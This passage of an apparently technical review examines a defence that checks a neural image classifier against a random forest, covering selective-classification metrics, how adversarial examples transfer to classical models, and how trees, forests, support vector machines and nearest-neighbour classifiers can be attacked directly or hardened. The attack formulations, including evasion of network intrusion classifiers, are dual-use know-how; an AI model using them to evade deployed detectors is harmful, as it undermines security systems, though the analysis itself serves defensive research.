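Alkhowaiter and colleagues reply that many flags on clean images are useful, because they stop the network's ordinary mistakes from reaching the user. This is a good argument when someone can act on the flag. A physician who rechecks a scan loses a few minutes and may catch a mistake. A car approaching a junction can't wait for a person to check the sign, so the flag helps only if the car has a safe fallback, such as slowing down. A security team that investigates each flag as a possible attack would gain little from learning that the network had made an ordinary mistake.

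The argument also weakens as k rises, since a list of 14 classes already lets through more than half of the network's mistakes. It doesn't apply to outcome D, where the network's label was right.

### Counting answers as well as errors

A fairer measure would show both how often the system answers and how often its answers are right. Selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer, provides one. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) credits the term to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who used it in 2010. The two main quantities are coverage, the share of images that the system answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. The six outcomes give both, with N as the total number of images:

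$$\text{coverage} = \frac{N_a + N_e + N_f}{N} \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{N_e + N_f}{N_a + N_e + N_f}$$

A detector that flags everything no longer looks good once coverage is measured, because it has zero coverage. As *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) explains, rejecting more examples reduces selective risk but also lowers coverage, so neither number means much alone.

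In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), Traub, Bungert and colleagues add a third quantity, generalised risk, which is the share of all images that receive a wrong label. They recommend it for comparing systems across every possible threshold, because averaging the selective risk gives too much weight to mistakes made with high confidence. Switching to their measure changed the ranking of methods on five of the six data sets they tested.

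The table applies these measures to the 10,000 images with ten attacks. Both estimates for k = 22 assume that the forest's list includes the network's label for 77% of the images the network classifies correctly, and that two of the ten attacks pass. The optimistic estimate treats the network's ordinary mistakes as random labels and assumes the test accepts 21% of them. The cautious estimate assumes it accepts 55%, as it appears to have done at k = 14, but this is probably too low for a list of 22.

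| System | Coverage | Answers that are correct | Images given a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| With mismatch test, k = 22, optimistic | 64% | 93% | 5% |
| With mismatch test, k = 22, cautious | 72% | 83% | 12% |
| Flag everything | 0% | no answers | 0% |

Either estimate would be a real improvement in the quality of the answers, but 28% to 36% of the images would go unanswered. One could also reject images without a forest, by leaving out those on which the network is least confident. The paper does not compare the two methods at the same coverage, which would be a useful experiment on both clean and attacked images.

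Coverage also matters under attack, since an attacker may be satisfied with making the system refuse to answer. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) defines a loss that penalizes rejections caused by an attacker as well as wrong labels. Under that measure, failing to label an altered stop sign may still count as a loss, whereas the driving weights used by Alkhowaiter and colleagues assign it a gain of 0.5.

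## Whether attacks on networks carry over to classical models

The mismatch test assumes that an alteration aimed at the network leaves the forest's list largely unchanged. The immunity hypothesis of Alkhowaiter and colleagues is the strong form of this assumption, and it is based on the attacks' use of network structure. The test needs only the weak form, which is that small changes aimed at a network rarely change a classical model's answer, whatever the reason.

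Published experiments have given conflicting results. Alkhowaiter and colleagues attacked a network on CIFAR-100 photographs and found that the accuracy of a random forest barely changed. Other researchers found that, on handwritten digits, forests misclassified about three quarters of the adversarial examples made for a network.

### Measuring transfer

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made for one model that also fool another. To keep ordinary mistakes out of the count, one can use only images that both models classify correctly before the attack. If f is the network and g is the classical model, the rate is:

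$$T(f \to g) = \frac{\text{number of altered images that fool both } f \text{ and } g}{\text{number of altered images that fool } f}$$

Suppose a neural network and a random forest both classify 1,000 photographs correctly. An attack fools the network on 800 of them, and 120 of those 800 also fool the forest. The transfer rate is 120/800, or 15%.

Researchers calculate transfer rates differently, so their figures are hard to compare. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a study of 18 image networks, divides by all the altered images, including those that failed to fool the network they were made for. That would give 12% in the example. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) reports the share of altered images that the second model misclassifies, which can include images it would have misclassified without the alteration.

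### Why a nearest-neighbour label is hard to move

The simplest nearest-neighbour classifier, with k = 1, copies the label of the closest stored image. Suppose that image is at a distance s from the photograph, and the closest stored image with any other label is at a distance o. An attacker then alters the photograph by an L2 distance of d. The distance to the first image can grow to at most s + d, and the distance to the other can shrink to no less than o − d. The label therefore cannot change as long as s + d is smaller than o − d, which is the same as:

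$$o - s > 2d$$

Alkhowaiter and his coauthors used a budget of ε = 0.03 for PGD, which limits d to at most √3,072 × 0.03, or about 1.66. A gap of more than 3.33 between the two distances therefore guarantees that the label stays the same. For their FGSM budget of 0.007, a gap of 0.78 is enough.

The guarantee probably covers few CIFAR-100 photographs. Classifiers that compare raw pixels often misclassify these photographs, which suggests that images of different classes tend to be about equally close. But a label can also survive without the guarantee, because the direction of the change matters as well as its length. If a is the nearest stored image, b is an image with another label and δ is the attacker's change, then b becomes closer than a only if:

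$$2\,\delta \cdot (b - a) > o^2 - s^2$$

Only the part of the change that points from a towards b counts. Suppose s is 8, o is 9, and a and b are 12 apart. The photograph must move at least 17/24, or about 0.71, in that direction. An attacker who knew both images could easily do this with a change of length 1.66. Changing every pixel value by 0.03 with random signs produces a change of the same length, but typically moves the photograph only about 0.03 in any given direction.

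An attack on a network follows the network's gradient rather than random signs, without using the positions of the stored images. It changes the nearest-neighbour label only if the gradient happens to point towards stored images of another class. If more than one neighbour votes, several may have to change before the label does.

### How a small change reroutes a tree

A decision tree's test, such as "value 1,407 is above 0.62", gives a new result only if the value lies within ε of the threshold and the change pushes it across. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 6% of them lie within 0.03 of a typical threshold. A change that takes no account of the threshold pushes about half of those across it, so each test has a 3% chance of flipping. For an image that passes through 20 tests on different pixel values, the chance that at least one flips is:

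$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^{20}$$

| Change to each pixel value | Chance that one test flips | Chance that the path changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 0.7% | 13% |
| 0.03 | 3% | 46% |
| 0.25 | 25% | more than 99% |

The estimate is rough, especially for MNIST, where most pixels are almost black or almost white. Brightening a black pixel by 0.25 doesn't move it past a threshold of 0.5, but does move it past 0.1, which a tree might use to tell ink from blank paper.

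A new path may still lead to the same label, because different leaves can assign the same class. Averaging over many trees gives further protection. Suppose that 40 trees in a forest of 100 vote "fox" and 25 vote "wolf". A change of 0.03 reroutes the input in about 46 of the trees. If those trees vote in the same proportions as before, "fox" loses about 18 votes and gains about 18 new ones. The total varies somewhat by chance, but by a smaller share of the votes in a larger forest.

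Averaging works only if the trees' errors are largely unrelated. If the change makes the picture more like a wolf in ways the trees can detect, many of the rerouted trees will vote "wolf", and adding trees won't help.

Alkhowaiter and colleagues instead attribute the forest's resistance to each tree's random selection of features, which they argue eliminates the attacker's alteration. This is hard to accept for FGSM, which alters nearly every pixel value, so every tree tests altered values whichever features it selects. Averaging is a more plausible explanation.

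### Why different models can share a weakness

Attacks on a network may carry over to a classical model if they exploit more than the network's structure. Models trained on the same data learn to separate the same classes, and they may draw similar boundaries between them. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot et al., 2017) measured how far an image must move to reach the boundaries of different models and found that the boundaries lie close together in most directions. It also estimated that adversarial changes for an image span about 25 independent directions, a significant fraction of which two models may share. However, the paper constructed cases in which attacks do not transfer.

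*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proves that some simple networks share an adversarial direction with every linear classifier that fits the same training data. Linear classifiers include logistic regression and linear support vector machines.

The proof concerns classifiers whose region for one class, A, is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Take one training image from class A and another from class B, both classified correctly. Suppose some image in the region could be moved forever in the direction from the first training image to the second without leaving the region. Convexity implies that the same would be true of the first training image. But moving that image in this direction reaches the class B image, which is outside the region because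 it is classified correctly. So every image in the region must eventually leave it when moved in that direction.

Linear classifiers have convex regions, as do certain two-layer networks for one of their two classes, so the same direction works against both. However, the theorem does not limit how far the image must move, so a person may notice the change. It also does not cover random forests or k-nearest neighbours, whose regions are usually not convex.

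Charles and colleagues also showed that a direction that fools every linear classifier may not fool the networks. They suggest that attacks transfer more easily from a complicated model to a simpler one than the other way round. If so, a classical verifier is at a disadvantage, because the attacker starts from the neural classifier, which is the more complicated model.

### The evidence from photographs

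Alkhowaiter and colleagues tested a random forest and k-nearest neighbours on CIFAR-100 photographs before and after each of their four attacks on ResNet-34. They plotted how often the true class was among each model's top k guesses, for every k from 1 to 100. The before and after curves were so close that they appeared as a single line.

This is stronger evidence than a single accuracy figure, because the curve shows how many photographs have the true class in first place, how many in the first two, and so on. An attack that regularly pushed the true class down the forest's ranking would have lowered the curve somewhere, even if the forest's first choice was often wrong before the attack.

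The experiment supports the weak form of the hypothesis, but its curves show only what happens to the true class, while the mismatch test depends on where the network's wrong label ranks. An attack could raise that label from thirtieth to fifteenth place without pushing the true class off the list. With k = 22, the system would then accept the image.

### The evidence from handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested how well adversarial examples transfer between types of model. They trained a neural network, a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a k-nearest-neighbours classifier on 50,000 MNIST digits. They made adversarial examples for each model and tested them on all the others. They used FGSM with ε = 0.25 for the network, logistic regression and k-nearest neighbours, and their own method for the support vector machine, adjusted to make changes of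 similar average size.

The decision tree was the most vulnerable model. It misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the altered digits, depending on which model they had been made for, so it misclassified at least 47.20% of those made for the neural network. These rates are too high to be ordinary mistakes, because all the models were reasonably accurate on clean digits. The neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the altered digits, and k-nearest neighbours also resisted examples made for other models.

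Some of the highest rates did not involve a neural network, which contradicts the strong form of the hypothesis. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made to fool logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42% of them.

This experiment tested a single tree, whereas a forest averages the mistakes of many. Papernot and colleagues also combined their five models into an ensemble that chose the most common answer. It misclassified 44.14% of the examples made for logistic regression, although two of its five members were the resistant network and k-nearest neighbours. This ensemble is very different from a forest of hundreds of trees, but the result shows that voting gives limited protection when several members misclassify the same examples.

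Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, tested random forests directly. They trained one network on MNIST and made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 digits. They gave these 100,000 images to 100 random forests and to 100 other networks that differed from the original only in their random starting weights. On average, an altered image fooled 74% of the forests but only 8% of the networks. On these figures, a second network would have been a much better verifier than a forest.

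The examples came from a version of HopSkipJump, an attack that starts from an image of another class and moves towards the original while staying close to the network's decision boundary. An image that only just crosses one network's boundary may not cross another's. This probably helps explain the low transfer rate for networks, and it makes the high rate for forests more surprising.

Katzir and Elovici do not report the size of the alterations, which may have been much larger than those in the CIFAR-100 experiment. They also do not report the forests' accuracy on clean digits, but forests usually classify MNIST well, so ordinary mistakes are unlikely to explain much of the 74%.

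They concluded that transfer is less dangerous than people believe, because an attacker can't predict which images will transfer. Images that fooled many networks were only slightly more likely to fool many forests, with a correlation of 0.24. This unpredictability would matter to an attacker who has only one chance and needs it to succeed. It is less reassuring for the operator of a verifier, who would still miss many attacks if the average transfer rate were high.

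Charles and colleagues trained 50 networks and 50 linear support vector machines, each on 10,000 random MNIST digits, and attacked them with 40 steps of an iterated FGSM at perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.40. They also altered digits at random as a baseline. Examples made for networks lowered the support vector machines' accuracy far more than random changes did, though less than examples made for other support vector machines. Examples made for support vector machines fooled networks only slightly more often than random changes did, as the team's theory suggested.

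### Results from tables of data

Changes made to mislead a network can also mislead a forest when the input is a table of measurements. In *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples*, Moore, Hammerla and Watkins (2019) trained a small network to approve or reject loan applications, using records of 1,000 German applicants. They then searched for changes to an application that would reverse the network's decision. For applications on which the network and a forest of 100 trees had originally agreed, 86.1% of these changes also reversed the forest's decision.

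They wanted to explain decisions to applicants, so they limited the number of attributes that could change to 5, 7 or 10 but did not require the changes to be small. One example adds about four years to the applicant's age and raises her time in employment from under a year to between four and seven years. Such a change may justify a different decision from the forest, so the result is weak evidence about how forests respond to alterations too small to notice.

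A study of network traffic used much smaller alterations. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network and a random forest to sort traffic records into 12 classes, using 30 measurements per record. They made adversarial examples for the neural network with FGSM and tested the forest on the same examples. At ε = 0.01, a change of a hundredth of a standard deviation in each measurement, the forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8%, while the neural network, the attack's target, still classified 95.5% correctly.

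Larger changes made little further difference to the forest, which scored 26.6% at ε = 0.1. A forest that labelled everything harmless would score almost the same, since 66,299 of the 246,283 test records (26.9%) are harmless traffic. But Raj and colleagues say the classification of harmless traffic failed almost completely, which is hard to reconcile with a forest that labels everything harmless.

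They attribute the collapse to the sharp thresholds in decision trees. The data may also have made the forest unusually fragile. Each connection's measurements include a timestamp and an identifier, and a forest could reach near-perfect accuracy by placing thresholds in narrow gaps between recorded values. A tiny change would then push many records across the same thresholds. A forest that classifies photographs usually spreads its tests over thousands of pixel values, so the result may not apply to images.

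### What explains the conflict

| Study | Data | Model given the network's adversarial examples | Size of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alkhowaiter and colleagues | Photographs | Forest, k-nearest neighbours | 0.007 (FGSM), up to 0.03 (PGD) | Accuracy almost unchanged |
| Papernot and colleagues | Digits | Single decision tree | 0.25 | At least 47.20% misclassified |
| Katzir and Elovici | Digits | 100 forests | Not reported | 74% transfer on average |
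| Charles and colleagues | Digits | 50 linear support vector machines | 0.01 to 0.40 | Much more harm than random changes |
| Moore and colleagues | Loan records (tabular) | Forest | Up to 10 attributes, by any amount | 86.1% transfer |
| Raj and colleagues | Network traffic (tabular) | Forest | 0.01 standard deviations | Accuracy falls from 99.98% to 26.8% |

The size of the change probably explains much of the difference between the photographs and the single tree. An ε of 0.25 is about eight times the PGD budget for the photographs and 36 times the FGSM budget. By the estimate above, it would change almost every path through a tree, compared with 46% at 0.03 and 13% at 0.007. But size can't be the whole explanation, because k-nearest neighbours resisted the attack at ε = 0.25. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so such a change can be up to 7 units long, and the guarantee would require a gap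 of 14 between the two distances. Few digits are likely to have such a gap, so the label must have stayed the same because of the direction of the change. The traffic records are another exception, since a tiny change ruined the forest's accuracy.

Low starting accuracy could also hide transfer. Suppose a forest classifies 25 of 100 photographs correctly. An attack makes it misclassify 5 of those 25 but happens to correct 4 of its errors. Accuracy falls by only one point, to 24%, although the attack caused errors on a fifth of the photographs the forest had classified correctly.

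This can't fully explain the CIFAR-100 result. When the forest lists 22 labels, the list contains the true class for about 77% of the photographs. That share could have fallen a lot, but the curves coincide there too. The true class may have moved up or down the ranking for individual photographs, but the attacks did not push it down overall.

The forest's weakness may also protect it because it probably uses different features from the network. A network can recognise a fox by its shape and texture, while a forest that tests single pixels probably relies more on colour and brightness in particular places. An attack on the network's features may therefore have little effect on the forest. In MNIST, any model can infer a lot about the digit from the position of the ink, so a network and a forest are more likely to depend on the same pixels. If this explanation is right, a more accurate verifier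 could share more of the network's vulnerabilities, particularly if it learned from the network's own activations.

One experiment could separate these explanations by testing a forest on CIFAR-100 photographs altered to fool a network, at budgets from 0.007 to 0.25, and on photographs altered randomly by the same amounts. Counting only photographs that both models originally classified correctly would remove the effect of low starting accuracy. Comparing the two kinds of alteration would show how much of the forest's lost accuracy comes from the attack's direction.

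### Doubts about transfer between networks

The case for a classical verifier also depends on how often a second network would share the first one's mistakes. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the attacks seemed to lower the accuracy of VGG16 and DenseNet as much as that of their target, ResNet-34. But these accuracies are suspect, since ResNet-34's 22.58% accuracy under PGD is inconsistent with that attack's 98.83% success ratio.

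ResNet-34's reported accuracy under PGD, 22.58%, is almost the same as the share of photographs it misclassified before any attack, 22.54%. Alkhowaiter and colleagues may have counted only newly fooled photographs as errors, which would count the network's earlier mistakes as correct. This would give an accuracy of about 23.5% under PGD and 22.6% under DeepFool, but the reported figures are 22.58% and 25.78%, so the explanation fits only approximately. VGG16 and DenseNet also scored between 22% and 23% under PGD, even though their accuracies on clean photographs differed by more than six points. A counting error may have affected all three networks.

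Other studies found less complete transfer between networks. Katzir and Elovici repeated their experiment on CIFAR-10 with VGG19 networks, and an altered photograph fooled 36% of the other networks on average, although they all had the same design and training data. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* reports that examples made for VGG networks transferred better than those made for other designs, and that examples for some newer networks might transfer only within the same family. Transfer also sometimes depended on direction, as examples made for VGG16 often fooled Inception-v2, but those made for Inception-v2 rarely fooled VGG16.

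*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) suggests that attacks that fool their target network more often may transfer less well to other models. In its experiments, an iterative attack fooled its target more than 99% of the time, while FGSM fooled its target least often. PGD is also iterative, so its near-complete transfer in the CIFAR-100 experiment is unusual. A second network with a different design may therefore be a better verifier than that experiment suggests.

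### Whether two fooled models give the same wrong label

The mismatch test can still catch an attack that fools both models, because the models may choose different wrong labels. The ordinary transfer rate therefore overstates how often attacks evade the test when k = 1. When k is larger, the rate can understate this, because the wrong label may be on the forest's list even before the attack.

Katzir and Elovici measured how often networks gave the same wrong label. On MNIST, an altered digit fooled 8% of the other networks on average, and 2% gave the same wrong label as the original network. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 36% and 23%. When another network was fooled, it therefore gave the same wrong label as the original about a quarter of the time on MNIST and nearly two thirds of the time on CIFAR-10. Random choice among the nine wrong classes would produce a match about 11% of the time.

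If forests shared wrong labels at similar rates, the mismatch test with k = 1 would still catch most attacks despite the 74% transfer rate on MNIST, and between 18% and 47% would pass. But Katzir and Elovici describe their comparison of forests and networks as measuring shared wrong labels, which would mean that 74% of the attacks pass. That description is probably a mistake, because the 8% they give for networks in the same comparison matches their earlier figure for any wrong label.

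An attacker who wants a particular wrong label has a harder task than one who will accept any wrong label. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a study of large image networks in which examples aimed at a chosen class transferred much less often than those meant to cause any error. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a later survey, describes a similar result for networks of different designs. These findings concern networks, but they suggest that an attacker can't count on a forest to repeat a chosen mistake by chance. Waseda and colleagues examined whether models make the same mistakes or different ones in a 2023 paper subtitled *How They Fool Different Models Differently*. Alkhowaiter and colleagues cite it only as evidence that attacks transfer between networks.

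The number of classes also matters. Two fooled models can easily disagree when there are 100 classes, but when there are only two, as in the loan decisions, any two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. A mismatch test would therefore have accepted all of the 86.1% of changes that transferred to the forest. In a two-class image task, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour, the verifier can catch an attack only if its own classification is still correct.

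## Attacks aimed directly at classical models

In most of the transfer experiments, the attack was aimed at a neural network, and any effect on the classical model was a side effect. An attacker who targets the classical model directly can do much better, even if the model has no gradient. The attacker's problem is to find the closest image that the model labels differently:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x') \neq m(x)$$

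Here m is the classical model and d is the distance under the chosen norm. An attacker can also search for x′ without following a gradient. For example, anyone with a copy of a decision tree can read its thresholds to see exactly where its prediction changes.

### A single decision tree

Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box in the space of possible images, bounded by the thresholds on the path to that leaf. The attacker fools the tree by moving the image into the nearest box with another label.

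Suppose an image has only two pixel values, 0.47 and 0.64, and the tree has three leaves:

| Leaf | Value 1 | Value 2 | Label | Change needed | L∞ distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | below 0.50 | any | fox | none | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 or more | below 0.60 | wolf | raise value 1 by 0.03, lower value 2 by 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.50 or more | 0.60 or more | fox | raise value 1 by 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

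The image is in leaf A, so the tree labels it "fox". The gradient is zero there, so FGSM would leave the image unchanged. Leaf C is the closest other leaf, but it has the same label, so the attacker aims for leaf B and needs a change of just over 0.04 in the L∞ norm. The calculation also proves that no change of 0.04 or less can fool the tree on this image, so the usual budget of 8/255, about 0.031, would not be enough.

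A program can do the same for a real tree by measuring the distance to every leaf, which is quick even with thousands of leaves.

### Why forests are harder to attack

In a forest, an image reaches one leaf in every tree, and the label depends on the whole combination of leaves. Some combinations are impossible, since a pixel value can't be below 0.3 in one tree and above 0.4 in another, but the number of possible ones grows quickly as trees are added. Devos, Perini and colleagues counted them in *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* for boosted trees, which are built one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. On housing data with only eight attributes, and with trees at most five tests deep, they found 62,248 possible combinations for six trees and 385,214 for eight.

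*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that finding the closest adversarial example for a tree ensemble is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof uses 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause involves three variables, as in "A or B or not C". One can build a small tree for each clause that outputs 1 if the clause holds, and make the ensemble change its label only if every tree outputs 1. Any input that changes the label then solves the puzzle, so a fast attack that worked on every tree ensemble would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

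This is a statement about the worst case, and the ensembles that people actually train can be much easier to attack. Kantchelian and his coauthors expressed the attack as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear inequalities in which some unknowns can take any value and others must be 0 or 1. The unknowns are the new pixel values fᵢ, a variable aₖ for each test, which is 1 if the new image passes it, and a variable r_L for each leaf, which is 1 if the new image reaches it. For an image whose original score is negative, the L∞ version is:

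$$\min B \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} -B \le f_i - x_i \le B & \text{for every pixel value} \\ r_L \le a_k & \text{for every test on the path to } L \\ r_L \ge \sum_k a_k - |L| + 1 & \text{for every leaf} \\ \sum_L v_L\, r_L \ge 0 & \end{cases}$$

Here |L| is the number of tests on the path to leaf L, and v_L is the amount the leaf adds to the score. Suppose a path has two tests. If the image passes both, the third line becomes r_L ≥ 1, so the image reaches the leaf. The second line becomes r_L ≤ 0 if the image fails either test, which keeps it from reaching the leaf. The last line requires the total score to change sign. Further inequalities link each aₖ to its pixel value, and a path that requires the image to fail a test uses 1 − aₖ in place of aₖ for that test.

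A general-purpose solver then finds the smallest possible B and proves that no smaller value works. This took between a few seconds and 30 minutes. Kantchelian and colleagues also developed a faster attack that changes one pixel at a time, each time choosing the pixel that raises the score most. It found good adversarial examples in under a second, although they weren't always the closest.

### Why averaging gives little protection

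Averaging over many trees helps when a change to the image alters its path through the trees more or less at random, but someone attacking the model directly chooses which trees to affect.

In the earlier example of a forest of 100 trees, 40 vote "fox" and 25 vote "wolf". If each path has 20 tests and 6% of pixel values lie within 0.03 of a typical threshold, about 71% of the trees have at least one test that a change of 0.03 could flip, including about 28 of the trees that vote "fox". The attacker needs to move only 8 of those 28 to "wolf" for "wolf" to win 33 votes to 32. This is a rough estimate, because some of the new leaves would not vote "wolf" and changing two trees' votes may require moving the same pixel in opposite directions.

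Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, found a similar pattern in tabular data. They searched for the size of change that would fool an ordinary forest on about a tenth of the records it had classified correctly. Adding trees beyond a certain number had little or no effect on this size. On the larger and more complex data sets, smaller changes seemed to be enough to fool forests with deeper trees.

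### Attacking thousands of images

Repeated attacks on a forest can be sped up because they tend to change the same few pixels. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, made 10,000 adversarial examples from MNIST digits and found that fewer than 10% of the pixels were each changed in more than 5% of the examples.

One program for attacking tree ensembles first attacks a few hundred images and counts how often each pixel changes. It then holds the rarely changed pixels fixed and removes the branches that no image with those fixed values can reach, so it has a much smaller ensemble to search. Any adversarial example for the smaller ensemble also fools the full one. Across ten data sets, the restricted search was on average 9 times faster than the full search, but it found only about 90% of the adversarial examples that exist within the perturbation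 budget. A mixed version runs the full search whenever the restricted one fails, so it finds an example whenever the full search can. It was on average 4 times faster than the full search alone.

They applied both versions to the mixed-integer program and to Veritas, an approximate attack that searches for compatible combinations of leaves. These are the results for random forests, with 10,000 attacks on each data set and pixel changes of up to 0.3. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

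| Attack | Data | Full search | Restricted search | Mixed search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | MNIST | 36.6 minutes | 5.7 times faster | 4.8 times faster |
| Mixed-integer program | Fashion-MNIST | 56.2 minutes | 7.8 times faster | 4.3 times faster |
| Veritas | MNIST | 3.3 minutes | 3.2 times faster | 2.9 times faster |
| Veritas | Fashion-MNIST | 6.6 minutes | 3.6 times faster | 3.0 times faster |

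Even the full exact search took only about 0.2 seconds per digit, and Veritas about 0.02 seconds. But Cascioli and colleagues used small forests, limited to 25 trees for the exact attack and 50 for Veritas, with at most ten tests on any path. They also combined the ten classes into two. A forest that sorts CIFAR-100 photographs into 100 classes would probably be far larger, and an exact attack on it could take too long. However, an attacker needs only an adversarial example within the budget, not the closest one.

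The attacker may not need a copy of the forest. The Cube attack, which Devos and his coauthors used in their tests, makes a random change to the input, keeps it if the model's output moves towards the wrong label, and tries again.

### Support vector machines

A linear support vector machine is the easiest of these models to attack, because a formula gives the smallest change directly. If the score is g(x) = w · x + b, the shortest L2 step to the boundary is:

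$$\delta = -\frac{g(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w$$

For a linear model with score g(x) = w·x + b, the smallest change in the L2 norm that reaches the decision boundary has length |g(x)| divided by the length of w. In the L∞ norm, the attacker moves every pixel value by |g(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and a score of 0.5, that is 0.5/30.72, or about 0.016, which is about four brightness levels and half the usual budget. A slightly larger step crosses the boundary, though pixels already fully black or white may not be able to move in the required direction.

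No such formula exists for a kernel support vector machine, because its boundary is curved. The attacker instead uses the gradient that Biggio and colleagues give, and takes small steps against it if the image has a positive score. Each step moves the image away from training images of its own class and towards those of the other class. Nearby training images usually have the most influence on the direction of the step.

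A gradient attack on a kernel machine can fail even when a close adversarial example exists. If the kernel falls very quickly with distance, it is almost zero except very near a training image, so the gradient is tiny and gives little useful direction. A kernel machine that survives the attack may therefore be hard to search rather than robust.

### k-nearest neighbours

The stored images of a nearest-neighbour classifier divide the space of possible images into cells, each containing the points closer to one stored image than to any other. With k = 1, an attacker fools the model by moving an image into the nearest cell whose stored image has a different label.

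For each stored image b with another label, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ that brings the photograph closer to b than to every stored image a with the original label. Each a adds one condition, the same inequality as in the earlier comparison of two stored images. The conditions are linear in δ, so standard software can find the smallest change for each b. CIFAR-100 has 500 training photographs per class, which gives 500 conditions for each of 49,500 possible targets. Most targets can be skipped because the distance to the midplane between b and the nearest a is larger than the best change found so far.

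In the earlier example, a change of about 0.71 would be enough if no other stored image interfered. If the two stored images differed equally in all 3,072 values, each value would need to change by only about 0.013, or just over three brightness levels. A photograph can therefore be easy to attack directly even if an attack on a network would almost never move it in the right direction.

With k = 3, the attacker must change the majority among three neighbours. The 50,000 stored images form about 20 trillion possible groups of three, so a practical attack would examine only the groups close to the photograph. The attacker could also replace the vote with a smooth one that weights each stored image by its closeness, and follow the gradient of this smooth vote.

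### How small the changes are

Kantchelian and his coauthors compared several kinds of model at telling handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST. They trained boosted trees, a random forest, linear models, a kernel support vector machine and an undefended neural network with three small hidden layers. They then attacked each model on the same 100 test digits, which every model had classified correctly.

The boosted trees and the forest were very accurate, but they were consistently among the easiest models to fool, as measured by the L1, L2 and L∞ norms of the change and by the number of pixels altered. Changing 8 of the 784 pixels in a typical digit was enough to fool the boosted trees. The kernel support vector machine was the hardest to fool, and the neural network was also more robust than the tree ensembles.

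The comparison may overstate the gap between the trees and the other models. The solver found the closest possible adversarial examples for the trees, but gradient descent may have missed closer ones for the network and the kernel machine. The network was also tiny by modern standards, and the task had only two classes. Still, the result is strong evidence against treating a missing gradient as a defence, since the forest had no gradient and was easier to fool than models that had one.

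### Training trees to resist attack

Training a tree ensemble on its own adversarial examples can strengthen it. In an early version of their work, Kantchelian and his coauthors retrained their boosted trees 60 times on digits with up to 10 pixels changed. An attacker then had to change 30 pixels in a typical digit instead of 8, and the model made slightly fewer mistakes on clean digits. But it became easier to fool with small changes spread over many pixels, which is how the usual attacks on image classifiers work. A later version, which added adversarial examples while building each new tree, had the same problem.

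Other methods change how the training program chooses each test. With a threshold of 0.60, an ordinary program treats values of 0.61 and 0.90 alike because both are above it. A robust program accounts for an attacker who can change a value by up to 0.03, which is enough to push the first value below the threshold but not the second. It therefore tends to choose thresholds with few training examples nearby. GROOT is a fast method of this kind. Robust boosting instead changes the loss used to build boosted trees.

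Gerlach and colleagues compared these methods on six tabular datasets. Accuracy under attack is the share of records that a model still classifies correctly under every change within the budget.

| Model | Fraud data: accuracy | Fraud data: under attack | Fraud data: training time | Wine data: accuracy | Wine data: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 seconds | 97% | 86% |
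| GROOT forest | 77% | 76% | 2.5 seconds | 97% | 86% |
| Robust boosting | 78% | 78% | 2,823 seconds | 94% | 83% |

GROOT almost eliminated the damage on the fraud data and made no difference on the wine data. The budget for the fraud data was tiny, about 0.00015, so the gain there doesn't show that GROOT would withstand larger changes. The ordinary forest's result is also odd, because it lost almost nine tenths of its accuracy although the researchers chose budgets that should have removed only about a tenth.

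Cascioli and colleagues also tested GROOT forests on images, training them on two-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 0.3. The forests were harder to attack than ordinary ones and kept at least 90% of their accuracy. Classifying CIFAR-100 photographs is much harder, though, and a verifier that already ranks the true class poorly has little accuracy to lose.

Choosing a tree that differs from the one the attacker targeted can also help. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with many trees that fit the same data almost equally well. The researchers attacked the best tree with Kantchelian's method and tested the altered records on the others. The trees whose predictions differed most from the attacked tree's resisted best, with a correlation above 0.7 on four of six data sets. For a verifier, this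 would be a trade-off, because a model that often disagrees with the classifier it checks also raises more false alarms. The experiment also doesn't show that the other trees would resist an attack aimed at them.

### Proving that no attack exists

The mixed-integer program can also verify a model. If the solver proves that the smallest successful change is larger than ε, no attack of size ε or less can change the label. The guarantee covers one image under one norm, and it doesn't show that the label is correct. It also wouldn't directly cover a top-k list, because it applies only to the forest's top label.

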